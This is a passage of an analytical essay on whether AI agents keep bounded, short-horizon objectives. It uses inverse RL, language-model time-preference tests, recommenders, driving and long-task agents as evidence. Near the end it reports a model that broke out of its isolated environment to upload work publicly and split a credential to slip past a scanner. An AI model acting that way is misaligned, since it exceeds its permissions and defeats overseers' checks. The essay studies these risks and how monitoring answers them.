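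Researchers narrow the possibilities by observing several agents that have the same reward but different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition under which observing two such agents in the same environment identifies the reward up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, point out that such results assume the discount factors are known. They study rewards that depend only on the state, which rules out Ngo's construction. For one of the two standard methods they examine, if the assumed discount factor is wrong, either no reward reproduces the behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors had any reward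 that fit the behaviour.

A builder can often avoid the problem by using payoffs whose ratio is known. When the bill grows a hundredfold, from 40 to 4,000, the last day on which the agent with γ = 0.9 responds moves from day 15 to day 58. If the agent counts the larger bill as a hundred times worse, the builder can calculate γ ≈ 0.90 from that 43-day shift, however the agent weighs a bill against earnings.

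The same comparison also reveals a cut-off. For the agent without a terminal value, the smaller bill implies a γ between 0.50 and 0.63 and the larger one a γ between 0.05 and 0.14, so no single γ fits both. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods would not test for this because they are designed for agents that discount exponentially, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024).

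### Time preference in language models

Because a tester can't read a planning horizon or terminal value in a language model's code, researchers have asked models to choose between less money sooner and more money later.

In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The experimenters asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the trials. The interest rate that best fitted the choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but one model scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, and in a check on six models, adding a user's name made no significant difference. But a model that chooses for a user may just apply what it knows about interest rates, and *EconEvals* does not settle whether the results hold in other contexts.

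*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less consistency. A coherent agent should choose to wait more often when the delayed reward is larger or the delay is shorter. Most models in this study, including several reasoning models, did not show that pattern in their fitted choices, so no discount factor describes them well.

How patient a model appears also depends on how it is tested. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B a 27-question test designed for people. They estimated k, the discount rate in the formula amount/(1 + k × days). The model's k was 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for a human control group, which suggests great patience. They then varied each later sum to find where the model changed its answer. The mean k from these switching points was 0.076, about thirty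 times as high. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

In another experiment, which comes closer to moving a payoff, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each. The prompts offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and most stated a time horizon. With a horizon of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers suspect that the Claude models simply took the smaller sum whenever the horizon was under ten years. That rule gives the correct answer for these two delivery dates, so distinguishing it from reasoning about the deadline requires a test that varies the dates.

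Prompts can also shift a model's time preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. A measured time preference therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

Inspecting a model's internals doesn't yet show reliably whether its objective is bounded. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could best read Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's preference between short-term and long-term answers at layer 26, but changing the activity there had little effect on its choices. The same kind of change at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

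All these money questions measure what a model says about delay, since nothing later in the task depends on its answer. An agent could answer patiently while acting only for the next step, or answer impatiently while acting for the long term. A better test would give the model a task of several steps and delay the reward for an early action beyond the model's training horizon. Models trained with MONA would suit this test, since their training horizon is a single step.

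### How many trials

If an agent responds to payoffs beyond its limit in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. A tester who sees no violations in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no violations, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would still average ten violations a day.

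The calculation requires independent trials, so 300 runs of a deterministic planner on the same machine count as one. The tester also needs an agent that ought to fail, such as the same planner with a long-run terminal value. If that agent also passes, passing the test is not evidence that an agent's objective is bounded. A team that repairs its agent after each failure should use new situations for the final trials, because otherwise it selects for agents that pass the old ones.

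The bound applies only to situations like those in the trials, with payoffs of similar size. With γ = 0.9 and an exact terminal value, the maintenance agent would ignore a bill of 4,000 on day 100 but would service the machine to avoid a bill of a million.

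## Whether bounded objectives survive competition

An agent that passes every test of its horizon keeps its bounded objective only as long as its builder chooses. In the maintenance example, the three-day agent earns 10 over five days without a terminal value and 40 with one. If rival firms ran these two versions, the firm earning 10 would soon have a reason to add the terminal value.

### Why builders might lengthen the horizon

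Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a well-known argument of this kind, although it is about whether AI systems act, not how far ahead they look. It compares *tool AIs*, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, with *agent AIs*, which act on their own.

Gwern expects agents to win partly because they are faster. If human checks take up half the time of every decision in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed, so a firm gains a lot by removing the checks. He also expects agents to learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to compute. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human Go moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because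 an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. This assumes the agent has enough data to recognize when acting does not help.

Similar reasoning applies to the horizon. Let L(a) be the long-run result of plan a that the builder is paid for, and let S(a) be the part of it that falls within a bounded window. If a_S is the plan with the highest S, then

maxₐ L(a) ≥ L(a_S).

A perfect planner that maximizes L therefore never earns less than one that maximizes S. But real planners have imperfect models, and Jiang and colleagues showed that planning over a shorter horizon can give better long-run results when data are scarce. The gain from a longer horizon also varies by task. It was large in the maintenance example but negligible for the machine whose error doubles at every step, once the search covered four steps. Competition should therefore put much more pressure on some bounded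 objectives than on others.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that companies build agents because users want them. A company that uses MONA would also have to give up strategies that surprise its overseer, which a rival could exploit.

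### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects general AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task. He claims that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. His main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to translate the current text. Builders of bounded planners want the same combination of broad knowledge and a short objective.

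In his view, competition can even favour such systems. A translation system that spent computation on acquiring resources or protecting itself would cost more to run without translating any better. Builders who optimize for quality and efficiency would therefore tend to remove this behaviour, along with any planning that the task doesn't need.

Drexler relies on people for decisions with long-run consequences. He concedes that the need for speed will push armies and trading firms to give AI direct control of missiles and trades. But strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very rapid responses. Leaders can therefore keep choosing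 the strategy themselves without slowing the response, and Drexler expects them to want to.

This answers Gwern's point about speed well when a few large decisions matter. It works less well for a business that makes millions of small decisions whose effects add up over months, because nobody can review options for each one. Drexler also shows that a task can be bounded, but not that the bounded version earns the most. He warns that a reinforcement-learning system told to maximize the flow of money into an account might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

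Much of the disagreement depends on whether jobs affect each other's value. If they don't, a bounded service loses nothing. But if one decision changes what later decisions can earn, somebody has to account for the later results, and the cheapest way to do that may be to include them in the agent's objective.

### Refineries: a short controller under longer plans

Process control is the oldest test, and bounded controllers have done well in it. By 2003, Qin and Badgwell had counted more than 4,500 industrial applications of model predictive control (MPC). In Tariq Samad's 2017 survey of an industry committee of control specialists, 78% of respondents rated MPC's impact as high, and only simple feedback control scored better.

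MPC succeeds partly because engineers can usually make the planning window long enough for the process to settle after a change. Extending the window beyond that point brings little improvement. Engineers can also test the plant model separately and refit it when the equipment changes.

Competition has given refiners good reason to improve the optimizers above the controller, and how they plan purchases and maintenance, without changing the controller's horizon. This supports Drexler's claim that bounded components can be competitive, but here they are parts of a system that plans further ahead.

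### Recommendations: longer objectives that paid

Recommendation systems are better evidence for Gwern's side. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) says that companies almost always train these systems on short-term measures such as clicks, even though they want users to return for months.

YouTube tested a longer objective with a method called SlateQ, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes. A *slate* is a set of videos that appears on the screen together. Estimating the long-run value of every possible slate would take far too much data, so SlateQ computes it from the values of single videos:

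Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i).

Here s is the user's situation, P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks video i from slate A, and Q(s, i) is the expected engagement from that point on if they do. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that the method assumes the user picks one video and only that video affects what happens next. With ten candidates and three places there are 120 possible slates, but the system needs only ten values of Q, one for each video.

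The SlateQ team tested its method in live experiments on YouTube. The objective covered the rest of a viewing session, which ends when the user leaves the app or returns to the home screen. That is longer than one click but far shorter than a user's relationship with the site. Maystre and colleagues found similarly short horizons in two other systems, which used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation. These give effective horizons of about 1.7 and 10 recommendations.

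Gwern cites a different YouTube system, which used the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE. In a 2019 talk, its lead author called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and attributed the gain to leading users "toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. By this account, the system performed better partly by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service shows why designers might not want to give a system an incentive to change its users.

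Spotify went further, with an objective that covers about two months of listening. Its designers noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Suppose users try show A 50% of the time when it is recommended, and show B 30% of the time. A first listen lasts 30 minutes, and users who form a habit listen for another 240 minutes over two months. If 10% of those who try A form a habit and 40% of those who try B do, then recommending A yields an average of 15 minutes from first listens and 27 in total, while recommending B yields 9 and about 38. A system that counts two months of listening therefore recommends B, where a myopic one would recommend A.

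The real system starts with Spotify's existing predictions of how a user will respond to a recommendation. It then estimates how each response would change the user's relationship with the show and uses a "stickiness" model, which works like a terminal value, to predict how much listening would follow.

In one live test, the new system increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the affected users. Part of this gain could have replaced other listening, but Maystre and colleagues also report a larger test in which changing a small part of the app improved results across the whole app. Both results come from the company that built the system, and they measure listening, which may not match what users would want on reflection.

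If long objectives pay this well, it is worth asking why they were so rare. Maystre and colleagues give three practical reasons:

- *Noise.* One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening. They compare measuring it to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.
- *Attribution.* A habit may depend on the first recommendation, on later reminders, or on a playlist that came before both.
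- *Coordination.* Separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimizes its own immediate results.

Spotify dealt with the noise by assuming that long-run benefits come mainly through habits with particular shows. In offline experiments, this cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general method. The assumption also limits what the system optimizes, because the system predicts only future listening to the recommended show.

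Waiting two months to judge a new podcast was still a serious drawback. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a method that updates its prediction of the final result as partial evidence arrives, such as whether a user comes back in the first week. Spotify adopted it for podcast recommendations worldwide after a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users and further tests. Long objectives had been possible for years, and companies began to use them more as they became easier to learn.

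### Driving: merged modules, short plans

Early self-driving software was usually a chain of modules. One detected other road users, the next forecast their movements, and a planner searched for a path using a hand-written cost function. Errors in one module passed to the next, and engineers tuned each module for its own score, which might have little to do with good driving.

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu, Yang and colleagues connected these stages in one network, UniAD, and trained them together to improve the final plan. On recorded drives, UniAD's planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the actual path over three seconds, and 0.31% of its plans would have caused a collision, compared with 2.11 metres and 0.71% for an earlier end-to-end system. The network did not control a car in these tests, so they don't show how it would recover from its own mistakes.

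UniAD's parts are less separate than those of the older chain, but merging the modules did not lengthen the planned path, which still covers only three seconds. UniAD's objective horizon is harder to determine because a system that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn their longer aims, such as changing lanes now for an exit a minute away.

Companies have moved in the same direction. Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software describe a single network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as a large model trained end-to-end that still outputs other road users' predicted behaviour, a map, and signals for checking the car's planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end network drives and a conventional safety system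 runs beside it.

Waymo and Nvidia thus gave up much of the separation between prediction and planning but kept a separate check on the result. The quadcopter controller from Hose and colleagues used the same arrangement, which lets engineers benefit from joint training without trusting every output of the network.

### Language-model agents: longer tasks

Companies now train language models to work on tasks for hours or days. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates each model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

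In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

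METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, which can be much longer than the horizon of its objective. Suppose a ten-hour task has 60 steps that would each take a person ten minutes, and an overseer judges every step separately. An agent trained only on those judgements could complete the whole task. METR would then measure a long time horizon, although the agent's objective never extended beyond the current step.

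The time horizon can also grow while the objective stays the same. An agent that fails at each step with probability ε succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/ε steps, according to the formula that LeCun applied to tokens. Reducing ε from 1.2% to 0.6% increases the length of those tasks from about 57 steps to 115.

Even so, developers have a practical reason to lengthen the objective. A finished program or proof is often easier to check than each step towards it, so rewarding the model once, at the end, is convenient. If that reward trains every earlier step, the objective covers the whole task.

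OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In another test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post the result only on the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions instead, spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, and uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI quickly withdrew the upload, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

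In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked an attempt because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each action could look acceptable by itself, but the sequence bypassed the scanner.

Neither case shows an aim beyond the current task, and OpenAI does not describe how it rewarded the model. An agent whose objective ended with the task could have done the same things. But an hour of searching for a weakness helps the agent only later, so an objective that covers a few hours may already be long enough for some of the schemes that a cut-off is meant to prevent.

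These cases also show that scanning single actions cannot remove an incentive the model has already learned from whole tasks. MONA applies its step-by-step approval during training, when it can keep the incentive from forming. OpenAI instead paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access without shortening the tasks.

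### Two changes that can happen separately

The four fields show that a system can lose its modules without getting a longer objective, and the reverse.

| Field | Are the parts still separate? | Has the objective lengthened? |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries | yes | not in the controller, though the layers above it look further ahead |
| Podcasts at Spotify | yes, with an added model of later listening | yes, from the first response to about two months |
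| Driving | less than before, apart from safety checks | no clear sign in published planners |
| Language-model agents | mostly not, since one network predicts and acts | probably, where the reward comes at the end of longer tasks |

Spotify's engineers could restore their earlier objective by removing the stickiness model. Separating UniAD's predictions from its objective would be much harder, even though its plans are short. Training a world model on long-run value, as in MuZero, both extends the objective's horizon and makes the objective hard to separate from the predictions.

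A safety team therefore has to keep the modules separate and also limit the objective's horizon. Even with separate modules, a product team can add a long-run value to the score. Joint training can also make the world model useless as an independent check, even if the horizon stays short.

### Pressures in the other direction

Builders have a reason to keep modules separate, because it makes the system easier to debug. When a car with separate modules brakes unnecessarily, an engineer can replay the recording and find out whether the error was in perception, prediction or planning. Builders also have a reason to prefer short objectives, because a team can tell within days whether a change increased clicks but may need months to see its effect on subscriptions.

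Certification favours parts that an inspector can test against a fixed requirement, such as a check that rejects any path too close to a pedestrian. These parts do not always include a short objective, because the usual stability proof for MPC relies on a terminal cost, and an engineer who needs that proof may choose a longer objective for safety reasons.

Liability can also either encourage or discourage bounded objectives. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. This gives makers a reason to keep components and records that can explain a failure. But makers generally remain liable for ten years, so they also have a reason to care about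 harm that appears late. They could add a long-range check, or they could include the expected cost of later claims in the agent's objective, which would lengthen the objective's horizon.

These pressures might not be enough for very capable agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They also doubt that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They mainly propose a legal ban on building such agents and strict government control of the resources needed to build them. They would also require developers to report relevant systems.

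A rule of this kind would put a firm with a bounded agent at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would be barred from building unbounded ones. The rule would apply only to sufficiently capable agents, so a podcast recommender could presumably keep its two-month objective.

The rule would need a definition of long-term planning that builders could not easily avoid. A limit on search steps would miss planning that reaches further ahead through terminal values or long time steps, and a limit on computing power would measure capability, not horizon. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own. That length is easier to observe, but it can differ from the horizon of the agent's objective. A refinery controller with a short objective acts every minute for months, and a far-sighted agent could do serious harm with one piece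 of advice. To check the objective, a regulator would need legal access to the developer's training records and would have to examine every route by which later results can affect the agent's choices.
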